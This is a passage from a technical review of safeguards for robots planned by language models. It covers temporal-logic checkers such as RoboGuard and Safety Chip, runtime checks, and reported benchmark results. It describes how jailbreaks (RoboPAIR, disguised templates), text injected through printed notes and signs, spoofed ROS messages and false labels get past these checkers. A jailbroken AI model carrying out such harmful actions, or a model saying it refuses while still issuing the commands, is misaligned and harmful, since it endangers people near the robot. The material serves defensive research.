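| GPT-4 alone | 37.6% | 2.2 s | 30.8% | 4.1 s |
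| Safety Chip with GPT-4 | 84.4% | 28.1 s | 73.2% | 52.3 s |
| Exhaustive search of the automaton | 84.6% | 140.7 s | 74.0% | 138.5 s |
| SELP without constrained decoding | 80.8% | 2.9 s | 69.6% | 3.5 s |
| SELP | 95.2% | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 7.6 s |

Exhaustive search would find a plan that satisfies the formula given unlimited time, but it often hit the 300-second limit. SELP and Safety Chip differ in speed partly because SELP uses a small model trained for these tasks, while Safety Chip uses GPT-4. Comparing SELP with and without constrained decoding is fairer. Constrained decoding roughly doubled planning time and raised the share of safe plans by 14 percentage points for the drone and 24 for the arm. It also made the drone's safe plans about 8 per cent slower to fly.

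Constrained decoding makes a plan satisfy the formula, but the formula may misstate the command. Between 2 and 5 per cent of translations are wrong, which probably accounts for some of SELP's remaining failures. SELP also writes the whole plan before the robot moves and has no feedback mechanism, so it can't respond if an action turns out differently than expected.

*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version of the method. It treats each complete action, such as picking up a particular object, as a single unit and enforces preconditions, goals and ordering on those units. This cut the memory needed for constrained decoding from more than 107 terabytes to under 2 gigabytes. On a real tabletop robot, every plan met its preconditions and goals by construction.

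### Checks written while the robot works

Many household dangers will not be on any approved list. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well planners avoid dangers that nobody has pointed out. In one example, the planner is told to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table completes the task but endangers the child, and putting it in a drawer is safer. Gemini 3 Pro produced a workable plan for 99.6 per cent of the tasks, but more than 28 per cent of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 had the best safety record of the 23 models, but nearly one in five of its workable plans was still dangerous. A checker like Safety Chip would catch the knife on the table only if someone had already approved a rule such as G (child-near → ¬knife-on-table).

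*RoboSafe* (2025; ICLR 2026) has a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write two kinds of check during the task. The model receives the robot's camera image and writes conditions as short pieces of Python code, which an ordinary program then evaluates.

Whether an action is safe can depend on the current situation. Turning on a microwave is harmless if it contains food but dangerous if it contains a fork. Before each action, the model lists the visible objects and their properties, retrieves three similar cases from a memory of past examples, and writes conditions that would make the action dangerous. If any condition is true, the system blocks the action.

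The second concerns the order of actions. At the start of a task, the model derives three types of rules from the instruction, and the system checks the steps taken so far against them.

| Type | Example | Similar formula |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | Take the fork out before turning on the microwave. | ¬microwave-on W fork-removed |
| Obligation | Turn the stove off within two steps of turning it on. | G (stove-turned-on → stove off within two steps) |
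| Adjacency | Follow one action immediately with another. | G (first-action → X second-action) |

If the robot is about to break one of these rules, the system inserts the missing action and then returns to the original plan, so it can enforce obligations as well as prohibitions.

The tests used three planner designs, all running on GPT-4o, in AI2-THOR. Dangerous instructions included pouring water on a laptop. The table gives averages over the three designs and includes two other safeguards. ThinkSafe asks a model to judge every action, and AgentSpec enforces fixed rules written by people.

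| Safeguard | Dangerous instructions carried out | Safe instructions carried out | Safe plans for long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% | 10.0% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% | 9.3% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% | 6.0% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% | 36.7% |

RoboSafe was only slightly better than ThinkSafe at stopping dangerous instructions. Its main advantage was letting the robot carry out most safe instructions. AgentSpec's result reflects the rules people had written for it, so it doesn't show how well a larger set of fixed rules would have done. On long tasks with rules about order, RoboSafe more than tripled the share of safe plans, but nearly two thirds of the plans still failed.

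*RoboSafe* reports that the safeguard raised the time for checking and carrying out an action from 0.13 to 0.15 seconds. A large model can't examine an image and write code in the extra 0.02 seconds, so the figure presumably covers only running the finished checks, and the full delay would be longer.

Nobody approves these checks. Python evaluates each one reliably, but the protection depends on whether the model detects the fork and writes the right condition. The system also saves to its memory any check that runs without errors, even if the check is wrong, so a mistaken check could influence later ones. An installation could combine the two approaches by enforcing a short list of approved formulas for the worst dangers and letting a model add further restrictions. As long as the model can only add refusals, its mistakes can't weaken the approved rules, though they can stop the robot from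 doing useful work.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) contrasts continuous checking during a task with RoboGuard, which filters a whole plan before the robot starts.

### Choosing a response to a breach

When a checker finds that an action would break a rule, it needs a fallback. The main options differ in how long they take, how many tasks they leave unfinished and how much they rely on the planner.

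| Response | Delay | Lost tasks | Dependence on the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the action | Very short | Many, if the planner keeps proposing it | Needs the planner to find an alternative |
| Explain and replan | At least one more model call | Few with a capable planner | Needs the planner to use the explanation |
| Substitute another action | Short if a program can find one | Few, though the result may not be what the user wanted | None for the substituted step |
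| Ask a person | As long as the person takes | Depends on whether anyone answers | None for the decision |
| Stop | None | The current task | None |

No trial in this section compared all five responses on the same tasks, so the table combines the trial results with inferences from how each response works.

Blocking alone is best suited to constrained decoding, where the planner can't repeat its choice. Otherwise, an explanation helps the planner find an alternative, and its quality matters. In one of Zhan and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 could revise its actions up to three times in simulation. The share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points when a formal checker provided a concrete example of a breach, and by 5.2 points when another instance of the same model judged the runs instead. That judge had missed or misidentified the danger in nearly 83 per cent of the unsafe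 runs. Both kinds of feedback improved task completion by about the same amount.

If the planner doesn't find an alternative to a prohibited action, the robot only fails its task. But when a rule requires an action, such as switching off the stove, the danger remains if the planner doesn't act on the checker's explanation or loses its network connection. The checker then needs to substitute an action of its own, as in *RoboSafe*.

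Substituting another action requires a program that can identify which alternatives would work. *SAGE* (2026) checks each step against a symbolic description of the scene, without using a language model. If a step can't work, for example because the plan puts something in a closed container, the system repairs it before the robot moves. This raised the share of successful steps by about 11 percentage points for a simple planner, but the gains were smaller and not statistically significant for planners that already made fewer mistakes. These repairs apply to steps that would fail, and finding a safe replacement for a dangerous step may be harder. For example, handing a child a spoon instead of a knife would be safe but probably wouldn't accomplish the task.

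A person can settle cases that the rules leave open, but the robot has to wait somewhere safe in the meantime. *Soteria* (2026), a system for software agents, includes such an approval step. If the approver says no, the system returns the reason to the language model, which can try something else.

The most drastic response to a breach is to stop the robot. In Obi and colleagues' system, the monitor checks some conditions before each action and others after it. Once it finds a breach, it rejects every later action, so the planner cannot restart the robot. This is useful when an attacker may control the planner, but a false alarm also ends the task. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that overly cautious monitors can cause frequent false stops. It recommends reporting how often a monitor intervenes and how often the robot recovers, along with safety,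 completed tasks and delay. Stopping can also be dangerous. In a demonstration of *RoboSafe*, the arm stopped after it had picked up a knife, and a robot that stops while carrying a hot pan may create a new hazard.

A checker can respond differently before and after an action runs. When a model in *Soteria* proposes an action that isn't available, it receives an error message listing the available ones and can correct itself. If an action has already run and its result contradicts the system's description of that action, the system aborts. The same distinction makes sense for robots. Before an action, the checker can usually let the planner try again. An unexpected result afterwards means that the checker's predictions were wrong, and it would need those predictions to judge the next plan.

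## Generating rules from the scene and checking whole plans

Safety Chip's rules name particular places and objects, such as the bathroom and the pie. A checker can't use a general rule like "harm no one" until someone has worked out which actions could hurt people in the robot's building. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025, published in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2026), Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues gave this job to a second language model. Their checker, RoboGuard, writes new formulas from the robot's map and then tests the planner's whole plan against them.

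### Why one rule needs different formulas

In an office, "harm no one" might rule out driving into a region where someone is standing. In a building with a single emergency exit, it might also rule out parking in front of that exit. The rules also depend on the robot's job. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), the first version of the paper, gives the example of a construction site, which a delivery robot should avoid but a disaster-response robot may have to enter.

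Some of this work doesn't need a language model. An engineer could write a template such as "for every region r that contains a person, G ¬goto(r)", and an ordinary program could fill in the regions from the map. But nobody could write a template for every object that might serve as a weapon or every position that might block an exit. A language model can often judge from the name of a room or object whether a rule applies. It can also be wrong, and in RoboGuard nobody approves the formulas before the robot uses them.

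### Keeping the user's text away from the rule writer

Before the robot starts work, an engineer gives the second model a description of the robot, a list of its skills and a few general rules. The trials used three rules: "respect privacy", "do not physically harm anyone" and "stay away from hazardous areas". During the task, the second model also receives the robot's world model, a graph of regions and objects. A link between two regions means the robot can drive from one to the other, and a link between an object and a region means the robot can reach the object from that region.

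The second model never receives the user's text. If an attacker convinces the planner that it is playing a villain in a film, the model that writes the rules knows nothing about the film. It takes the general rules one at a time, reasons in writing about how each applies to the current map, and then writes the formulas. RoboGuard joins them into a single specification:

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

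Each atomic proposition in these formulas combines a skill with a place or object on the map. If the map has two regions and the robot's only skill is "goto", there are two propositions, goto(hallway) and goto(office). This makes it easy to turn a plan into a trace with one moment per action. But the propositions describe only the robot's actions. For a rule such as "keep the window shut while the heater is on", there is no proposition for the heater, so the second model has to look up the heater on the map and decide whether to forbid opening the window.

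### A person enters the map

Suppose an attacker has persuaded the planner to find someone and collide with them. The robot starts in an office, and its map contains the office and a hallway but no people. The planner first sends the robot to the hallway to look around. While it is there, someone walks into the office, and the robot's camera detects them.

| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
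| Map | Office, hallway | Office, hallway, person in office |
| Formula for "do not physically harm anyone" | No restriction | G ¬goto(office) |
| Proposed plan | goto(hallway) | goto(office) |
| Result | Allowed | Refused |

The automaton for the second formula has one state for "not yet broken" and one for "broken", and the proposed action moves it directly to "broken". Ravichandran and colleagues saw the same sequence on a real robot. RoboGuard let the robot explore while the map showed nobody, but as soon as a person appeared, it blocked the robot from approaching them.

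RoboGuard checks plans only when the planner proposes them, so if the person had entered the office just after the second check, the formula would have come too late to stop the plan already under way.

The formula may also miss some ways of reaching the person. RoboGuard's "goto" skill plans its own route, and its "inspect" skill also moves the robot. If there is a chair in the office, inspect(chair) takes the robot into the room without using goto(office). If a kitchen lies beyond the office, goto(kitchen) may take the robot past the person. The second model has to identify these actions from the map and forbid them as well. Safety Chip avoids some of these gaps by computing which propositions change along the way.

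Hiding the user's text also prevents the model from distinguishing some harmless actions from harmful ones. A robot may propose goto(office) whether it was asked to bring someone a glass of water or to run into them, and the formula in the table blocks the action in both cases.

Finally, each check starts the automaton from its initial state, so it keeps no record of what happened under earlier plans. The count toward the Spot robot's limit of three hallway visits would restart at zero with every new plan, unless the map recorded the earlier visits and the second model took them into account.

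### What happens to a refused plan

RoboGuard's second stage, printed in the paper as Algorithm 1, works as follows:

1. Translate the proposed plan into a formula, and the formula into a sequence of moments.
2. Build a Büchi automaton from φ_safe.
3. Starting from the initial state, follow one transition for each moment of the plan.
4. If the last state is accepting, return the plan unchanged.
5. Otherwise, return φ_safe.

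If a robot has to inspect ten rooms and one of them is forbidden, the algorithm printed in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2026) returns a formula and no plan. A robot that inspects the other nine rooms satisfies the formula, but so does a robot that never moves, and the algorithm has no step that favors the first. This contradicts the paper's project page, which describes the result as a plan that "maximally follows user preferences" while ensuring safety, and the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, which says the system modifies unsafe plans minimally.

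Ravichandran and colleagues say they simplified an older method that does search for the best compromise. In Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, an engineer gives each formula a reward, and a program searches a model of the robot's possible movements for the trace with the highest total reward. If each formula's reward is larger than the rewards of all less important formulas combined, the program never sacrifices a formula to satisfy less important ones.

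Suppose the plan is to visit the hallway, the office and the kitchen, but the office is forbidden. Safety could be worth 8 points and the three visits 4, 2 and 1 respectively. A robot that visits the hallway and the kitchen scores 8 + 4 + 1 = 13, while a robot that stays still scores 8, so the search would keep as much of the plan as is safe.

This works only if each visit has its own formula. RoboGuard turns the whole plan into one formula, and in the 2013 method a formula earns its reward only if the trace satisfies all of it. With safety worth 2 and the plan worth 1, visiting two of the three rooms and visiting none would both earn 2. So even with the search restored, RoboGuard would need to split the plan into parts to follow the user's wishes as far as possible. The published attack success rates record only whether the robot did something harmful, not how much of a partly acceptable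 plan survived.

In practice, RoboGuard can pass a refused plan back to the planner, as Safety Chip does, and the version in a later independent test did so. The planner, which an attacker may be influencing, then determines how much of the original request is kept. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), which introduces a rival system called RuleGraph, describes RoboGuard as only one model call followed by an automaton check.

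### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem III.2, which was a remark in the first version of the paper, states that the second stage always produces a plan that satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposes. So no jailbreak, however it is worded, can get a plan that violates φ_safe through the second stage.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the formulas are correct. If the person is in the kitchen and the second model forbids the office, RoboGuard can let the robot run into the person without contradicting the theorem. Ravichandran and colleagues accept this and make the guarantee conditional on the generated formulas matching the designer's understanding of safety. The second model might also write formulas that contradict each other, for example by requiring a visit to the charging dock while forbidding the region that contains it. Then no plan can satisfy all the formulas, and the formula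 the algorithm returns is useless to the robot.

The argument for the theorem also has a problem with plans that end. The first version argues that both formulas are finite "and thus co-safe", so the automaton will judge the plan correctly. A formula is co-safe if every trace that satisfies it has a finite beginning that guarantees the formula holds, whatever happens next. "Eventually visit the kitchen" is co-safe, because nothing the robot does later can undo the visit. "Never enter the office" isn't, because the robot may still go in, however long it has stayed out. Every LTL formula is finite in length, so finite length can't make a formula co-safe, and the formulas RoboGuard needs most are prohibitions like this one, which aren't.

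The algorithm still gives the right answer for simple prohibitions, because a plan that has ended without breaking the rule cannot break it later. Other formulas need more care because RoboGuard builds its automata with Spot, a software library unrelated to the robot of the same name, and these automata read infinite traces. Spot's *Working with LTL formulas with finite semantics* explains how to adapt them for traces that end, which Algorithm 1 does not do. The user adds a proposition called "alive", which is true at first and later becomes false for good, and rewrites the formula so that everything it requires happens while "alive" is true.

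Take the rule "whenever you go to the stove, inspect it next":

G (goto(stove) → X inspect(stove))

Suppose a plan ends with goto(stove), so the robot stops at the stove and never inspects it. The automaton is then in a state that requires an inspection next, but it hasn't reached a forbidden transition. For this rule, every infinite trace that avoids forbidden transitions is acceptable, so that state counts as accepting and the algorithm allows the plan. Spot has a weak "next" operator, which is satisfied if the trace ends, and a strong one, which requires another step. The user presumably wants the strong one, but a model that writes ordinary LTL can't specify it.

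### Attacks in simulation and on a real robot

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with SPINE, a planner for robots that explore and map their surroundings. They chose seven harmful behaviours:

- finding the most harmful place to detonate a bomb
- blocking an emergency exit
- looking for a weapon
- knocking a shelf onto someone
- entering a dangerous area
- secretly watching a person
- running into a person

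There were ten wordings of each, for a total of 70 prompts. The team ran every prompt in three environments (small indoor, large indoor and outdoor), for a total of 210 runs for each kind of attack. They added and removed regions and objects in the environments at random.

The planner refused nearly all the prompts that asked for the behaviour directly, even without RoboGuard. The team then disguised the requests, first with a fixed template and then with RoboPAIR, an automated attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt until the planner complies.

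| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the planner alone | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the guarded robot | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map | – | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to RoboGuard's formulas | – | 3.8% |
| The same, with access to both | – | 5.2% |

One run in 210 is about half a percentage point, so neighbouring rows differ by about three runs at most. The rise from 2.3 to 5.2 per cent is about six runs. An increase is expected if an attacker who can read the formulas looks for something they don't forbid, but the prompts were rewordings of only seven behaviours, and a few awkward maps could account for much of the rise.

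The robot completed all the safe tasks both with and without RoboGuard. These tasks involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, so they don't show whether RoboGuard would let a robot bring someone a glass of water.

In another experiment, the team stopped the second model from reasoning step by step before it wrote the formulas. In the office-building environments, the attack success rate rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent. When they also raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, the rate reached 25.7 per cent. Raising the temperature made no difference if the model still reasoned first. The automaton check was the same throughout, so the additional successful attacks all came from worse formulas, which the theorem does not cover.

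The planner and the second model were both GPT-4o. RoboPAIR attacks succeeded against the planner 92 per cent of the time, but the second model's rules stopped nearly all of them. This suggests that hiding the attacker's text from the second model mattered more than using a more capable model. However, if GPT-4o misses a hazard when it plans, it may well miss the same hazard when it writes the rules. A jailbreak trial is unlikely to reveal this, because the attacker asks for harms that the model can already recognise.

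The team then tested the system on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot with a depth camera and a laser scanner. They used 35 prompts, five wordings of each behaviour. Every RoboPAIR attack succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded when RoboGuard was running, and the robot completed all ten safe tasks. Ravichandran and colleagues don't conclude that RoboGuard works better in the real world, because they had been able to build harder scenarios in simulation. Even if the 35 runs were independent, seeing no successful attacks would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 8 per cent.

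Each check took one call to the second model and, depending on the map, about 3,500 to 4,300 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Preparing an attack against the guarded robot took 15 calls and about 20,000 to 53,000 tokens. Ravichandran and colleagues count this difference as an extra burden on attackers. But an attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse it, while the robot has to run a check every time the planner proposes something.

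### An independent test on household tasks

RoboGuard performed much worse in a later comparison by other researchers. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six safeguards in AI2-THOR, the household simulator also used to test *RoboSafe*. They gave the robot 300 safe instructions and 300 harmful ones, which covered dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. They disguised the harmful instructions with five kinds of attack, including RoboPAIR. The planner in the table is GPT-4o.

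| Safeguard | Attacks that ended in harm |
|---|---|
| None | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% |
| RoboGuard | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading only the instruction | 20.1% |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% |

With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, RoboGuard reduced harm from 41.9 to 23.7 per cent. Llama Guard, a ready-made classifier that uses no formal logic, did slightly better.

Wang and colleagues also report that 82 per cent of attacks bypassed RoboGuard with GPT-4o and 93 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2. They define a bypass as a run in which the safeguard never intervenes. By that definition, RoboGuard would have intervened in only 7 per cent of runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, yet the share of runs that ended in harm fell by 18 percentage points. The most likely explanation is that runs in which RoboGuard refused a plan and then accepted a new one also counted as bypasses. If so, the bypass rate understates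 how well RoboGuard worked, and the harm figures are a better measure.

Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the gap between this test and the original one. Most of the original harmful behaviours depend on where the robot goes, which RoboGuard's map and propositions describe well. A fire or an electric shock usually depends on what the robot does with particular objects and in what order, so the second model has to write more complicated formulas.

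RoboGuard rarely blocked safe instructions, stopping 3.3 per cent of them with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner. RoboSafe prevented far more harm, but with GPT-4o it stopped 91 per cent of safe instructions. The robot completed only 11 per cent of safe tasks, compared with 65 per cent without a safeguard. RoboSafe's developers had reported that robots using it carried out 89 per cent of safe instructions in their own trials.

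With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboGuard's own processing took an average of 7.6 seconds per safe task, and safe tasks took 2.8 times as long as they did without a safeguard. With DeepSeek-V3.2, they took 15 times as long. RoboGuard presumably spent nearly all of its processing time writing formulas, since AgentSpec's fixed rules took almost no time. A delay of several seconds is tolerable before a robot sets off across a building, but it would be too long if someone stepped in front of the robot while it was moving.

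### Writing rules from camera images

Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate, current world model, and that LTL is a poor fit where safety depends on continuous motion. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) has since called for several layers of safeguards that take context into account. One such layer could work directly on what the robot sees and how it moves.

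Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, built CORE, a system that starts without a map. A model uses images from the robot's camera to mark parts of the scene as safe or unsafe, using four relations: on, near, around and between. For example, it might mark the area around a wet-floor sign as unsafe, or the space between traffic cones, even though the robot could easily drive through.

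A second program finds the signs and cones in the image and transfers the marked areas to a grid of the floor. For each cell, CORE counts how often the robot has seen it as safe and as unsafe. If a cell has been safe in three observations and unsafe in five, its estimated chance of being safe is 3/8. That is below the threshold of one half, so CORE treats the cell as forbidden.

CORE then uses a control barrier function to keep the robot out of the forbidden cells. At each moment it looks for the motor command u closest to the one that the robot's own controller proposed:

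minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to the robot staying in the safe area.

Unlike RoboGuard's printed algorithm, this measures how far the result departs from the proposal and keeps that distance as small as possible.

The team also tested whether rules have to come from the scene. In a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area, they compared CORE with a version whose language model had written its rules in advance, without seeing the place. Half of the 60 runs sent the robot towards somewhere it shouldn't go, and the other half were harmless.

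| System | Harmless runs completed | Unsafe runs prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied by people | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Rules written in advance | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Avoiding obstacles only | 100% | 0% |

The rules written in advance were too general to help, except with obvious cases such as prominent warning signs. On a real Spot robot in a laboratory, CORE handled 26 of 30 runs correctly. Most of the failures came from placing a rule in the wrong spot or misidentifying an object. In simulation, some failures occurred because the image-reading model recognised a hazard only after the robot had gone too far. The model took about four seconds to read each image. As with RoboGuard, it did worse without written reasoning. It marked the safe areas correctly in 61 per cent of images, down from 91 per cent, and the unsafe areas in 77 per cent, down from 85 per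 cent.

CORE's mathematical guarantee is weaker than RoboGuard's theorem, but it covers more of what can go wrong because it accounts for the chance that the model fails to notice a hazard. It guarantees that at least 90 per cent of journeys will stay out of unsafe areas. The team used 100 images of its own test environments to estimate how often the model misses hazards, so the 90 per cent figure applies only to places that resemble those environments.

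CORE's rules can only restrict where the robot may be, so they can't express rules about the order of events, such as "turn the stove off before leaving". Its developers suggest adding signal temporal logic to handle surroundings that change over time.

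## When the planner has been jailbroken

A planner that breaks a rule by mistake can usually find another way to do the task once it receives an explanation of the violation. A jailbroken planner works towards the attacker's goal, so a refusal only leads it to look for another way to cause the harm. Both kinds choose from the same list of skills, and a checker can't tell from a single proposal which kind of planner made it. Engineers therefore have to design the checker for a hostile planner.

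*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) used an automated attack, RoboPAIR, on a self-driving model, a wheeled Jackal robot with a GPT-4o planner, and the Go2, a robot dog already on sale. Often every attempt succeeded. *BadRobot* (2024) found that jailbreaks written for chatbots mostly failed to make a robot act, while attacks designed for robots worked much better. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* points out that a model can refuse in words and still issue the harmful commands. The checker therefore has to examine the actions, whatever the planner says.

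Some harmful requests don't need a jailbreak. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a September 2026 benchmark in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a third model controlled real robot arms. In 300 trials of five openly dangerous tasks, the models refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. Refusals therefore gave little protection, although a model that doesn't refuse may still fail to carry out the task.

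### Refusing without explaining

Suppose an attacker wants the robot to take a knife to a room where a child is playing. The checker rejects the plan with the explanation that a rule forbids carrying knives near children. A normal planner would then put the knife in a drawer, but a jailbroken one could use the explanation to infer that the rule covers only knives, and propose scissors instead.

Even with the explanation, the automaton still blocks the knife. The explanation helps the attacker only if the rules have gaps, but most household rules will have some. A safer design sends the explanation to the owner and tells the planner only that the checker has refused. The drawback is that Safety Chip's high completion rate depended on a planner that could learn from the checker's refusals. One compromise is to explain breaches of minor rules, such as which room to visit first, and to stop the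 robot after a serious breach or several refusals in a row.

A jailbroken planner can also turn on the stove and then propose no further actions, so the checker still needs its own way to turn the stove off.

### Every route to the motors

Suppose a rule forbids turning on the oven at night, and the checker blocks switchon(oven). If the planner can also send messages to the household's smart-home system, it can turn on the oven without moving the robot. The checker can enforce the rule only if it checks those messages too.

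An attacker may also be able to bypass the checker through the robot's own software. Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS) to pass messages between their programs. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a program can join a ROS network without proving its identity and send false messages. On such a robot, the motors might carry out a command that was never checked. To prevent this, the motor controllers should accept commands only from the checker.

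Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, calls for protection that doesn't depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that the robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. A brake that cuts power to the motors works whichever program sent the command. However, it can't detect unsafe uses of ovens or bleach, so it can't replace the rules.

### Harm assembled from permitted steps

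*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. Each step can be part of ordinary housework, and many unrelated steps may separate them. A checker that looks at one action at a time would allow all three.

Temporal logic handles this well if someone has written the rule:

G (bleach-poured-in-cup → (¬cup-used-for-drinks W cup-washed))

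Once the robot pours the bleach, the automaton moves to a state that forbids using the cup for drinks, and it stays there until the robot washes the cup, however many harmless steps come in between. But the checker has to keep this state when a new plan begins. RoboGuard restarts its automaton for every plan, so it would miss the danger if the bleach and the coffee were in separate plans, unless the map recorded what was in the cup.

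The rule also fails if the robot pours the bleach from the cup into the coffee machine, because the rule mentions only the cup. A more general rule would need a proposition for each container, such as "contains a cleaning product", and a program that updates these propositions whenever the robot pours something.

PROTEA uses language models to check plans for harm, with one model call to judge each action and another to update a record of the relevant objects. To test it, Altaweel and colleagues inserted 91 harmful behaviours into ordinary household plans. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. When the judging models were given a whole plan at once, at least 90 per cent of the plans they flagged were harmful, but some models missed a large share of the harmful plans. PROTEA can track dangers that nobody has written a formula for, but it relies on the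 judging model being trustworthy.

### Inputs the attacker can reach

A checker is only as reliable as the propositions it receives. Suppose a rule requires the robot to put the knife away before it leaves the kitchen. If the checker relies on the planner to report that the knife is in the drawer, a jailbroken planner can satisfy the rule with a false report. The checker should get this information from the gripper and a camera instead.

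Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) faced this problem in *When Prompts Control Robots*, when they measured attacks in a simulated kitchen. The robot system they tested, LLaMAR, uses a language model to decide whether each part of a task is complete. That model reads the same prompt as the planner, so text inserted by an attacker could affect both. They measured the results with an ordinary program that read the simulator's true state.

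Nagaraja and colleagues found that text in a robot's observations could steer the planner even when the user's instruction was untouched. The goals of these attacks included putting a knife in a microwave. When several robots shared one model call, text in one robot's observations could also affect the others. Giving each robot a separate call reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The team inserted the text directly instead of having the robot read it through a camera, so they treat their attack success rates as an upper limit.

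In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used signs to mislead models that control cars and drones. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 95.5 per cent against drones tracking an object, 81.8 per cent against driverless cars and 68.1 per cent against drones choosing where to land. These tests used simulators and driving photographs, but printed signs also overrode the navigation of a small real car.

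Samarakoon and colleagues tested notes that anyone could print. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables, three baskets and a note, and asked three models to plan how to put a fruit in the correct basket. GPT-4o planned what the note's author wanted in 27.0 per cent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4 per cent and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0 per cent. No robot carried out the plans, and newer models may do better.

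When a model followed a note, its written reasoning nearly always mentioned the note. So the models had read the text correctly, but wrongly treated it as a command. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* makes the same distinction, so a better camera won't solve the problem. The notes succeeded more often when the user's command stated the full sorting rule than when a short command only named the correct basket.

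Hiding all text from the model stopped every attack, but a robot that can't read may confuse bleach with fabric softener or miss the warning on a wet-floor sign. Telling the model to disregard written instructions let it keep reading and stopped 75 to 100 per cent of the attacks, depending on the model.

### Whether RoboGuard's rule writer is really shielded

RoboGuard hides the user's text from the model that writes its formulas, but that model still reads the map, which an attacker could influence. In the trials by Ravichandran and colleagues, the planner had an "inspect" skill that sent a question about an object to a vision-language model, and the answer could update the map. A jailbroken planner could therefore choose what to inspect and how to word the question, and the answer could reach the model that writes the formulas. Text on an object could reach it the same way.

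The trials didn't test this weakness, because even in the strongest attacks the attacker could read the map and the formulas but couldn't falsify the map. Ravichandran and colleagues say that protecting the map would require separate safeguards for perception.

A false label can do harm even if no model mistakes it for a command. If someone sticks a "water" label on a bottle of bleach, the map may record a bottle of water, and the rule writer will have no reason to restrict it. Treating all scene text as information instead of instructions wouldn't help, because the information is false. The robot would need a second source, such as the owner's list of where dangerous products are stored.

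Limiting the map to a fixed list of object types would keep free text away from the rule writer. The system could also let text in the scene add prohibitions but never remove them. A "wet floor" sign could then keep the robot out of the hallway, while a "safe to enter" sign would not lift an existing rule. An attacker could still use false warnings to stop the robot from working, but that is usually less dangerous than letting it pour bleach.

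### How RuleGraph separates safe and harmful requests

An attacker can also hide a harmful request among ordinary chores. RuleGraph, which *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* introduced in October 2026, tries to do the chores and leave out the harm. It takes over the planning itself, using a language model in most of its steps:

1. Before the user gives an instruction, a model turns six general principles into rules for the objects in the building. The principles cover privacy, property, physical harm, hazards, damage and clear exits. One rule might be "never touch a person while holding a knife".
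2. When an instruction arrives, RuleGraph divides it into parts. A model judges each part in the context of the whole instruction and looks for parts that are harmless alone but dangerous together.
3. Another call selects the relevant rules. It drops any rule that would make an approved part impossible.
4. A model writes a safe goal based on the approved parts, and another call checks it. If there is no safe goal, RuleGraph refuses the instruction.
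5. For each remaining rule, a model writes a plan to reach the goal. An ordinary program checks whether the robot can physically carry it out, and a model judges whether it follows the rule. The planner gets up to seven attempts.
6. RuleGraph combines these plans in pairs, checking each new plan against the rules of both, until one plan satisfies all the rules.

In one example, the user asks the robot to put a remote control, two books and a cup on the couch, switch on the television, and balance an open bottle on top of it. RuleGraph rejects the request to balance the bottle and keeps the rest. The three remaining rules lead to three different plans, which RuleGraph combines in two rounds into one plan that tidies the room without breaking any of the rules.

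The planner receives the safe goal, the rules, the objects and the robot's skills, but not the user's original instruction. It must explain how its plan avoids harm, but the judge is not given this explanation, so a persuasive excuse can't make a dangerous plan look safe. However, the models that judge the instruction and write the goal do receive the attacker's words.

### The comparison with RoboGuard and SafePlan

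RuleGraph's developers compared it with RoboGuard and SafePlan, a 2025 system by Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues. SafePlan screens the instruction, writes conditions for the task and checks a plan against them. Another system in the comparison wrote one plan for the whole instruction and revised it after feedback from a judge. All the systems used GPT-4o.

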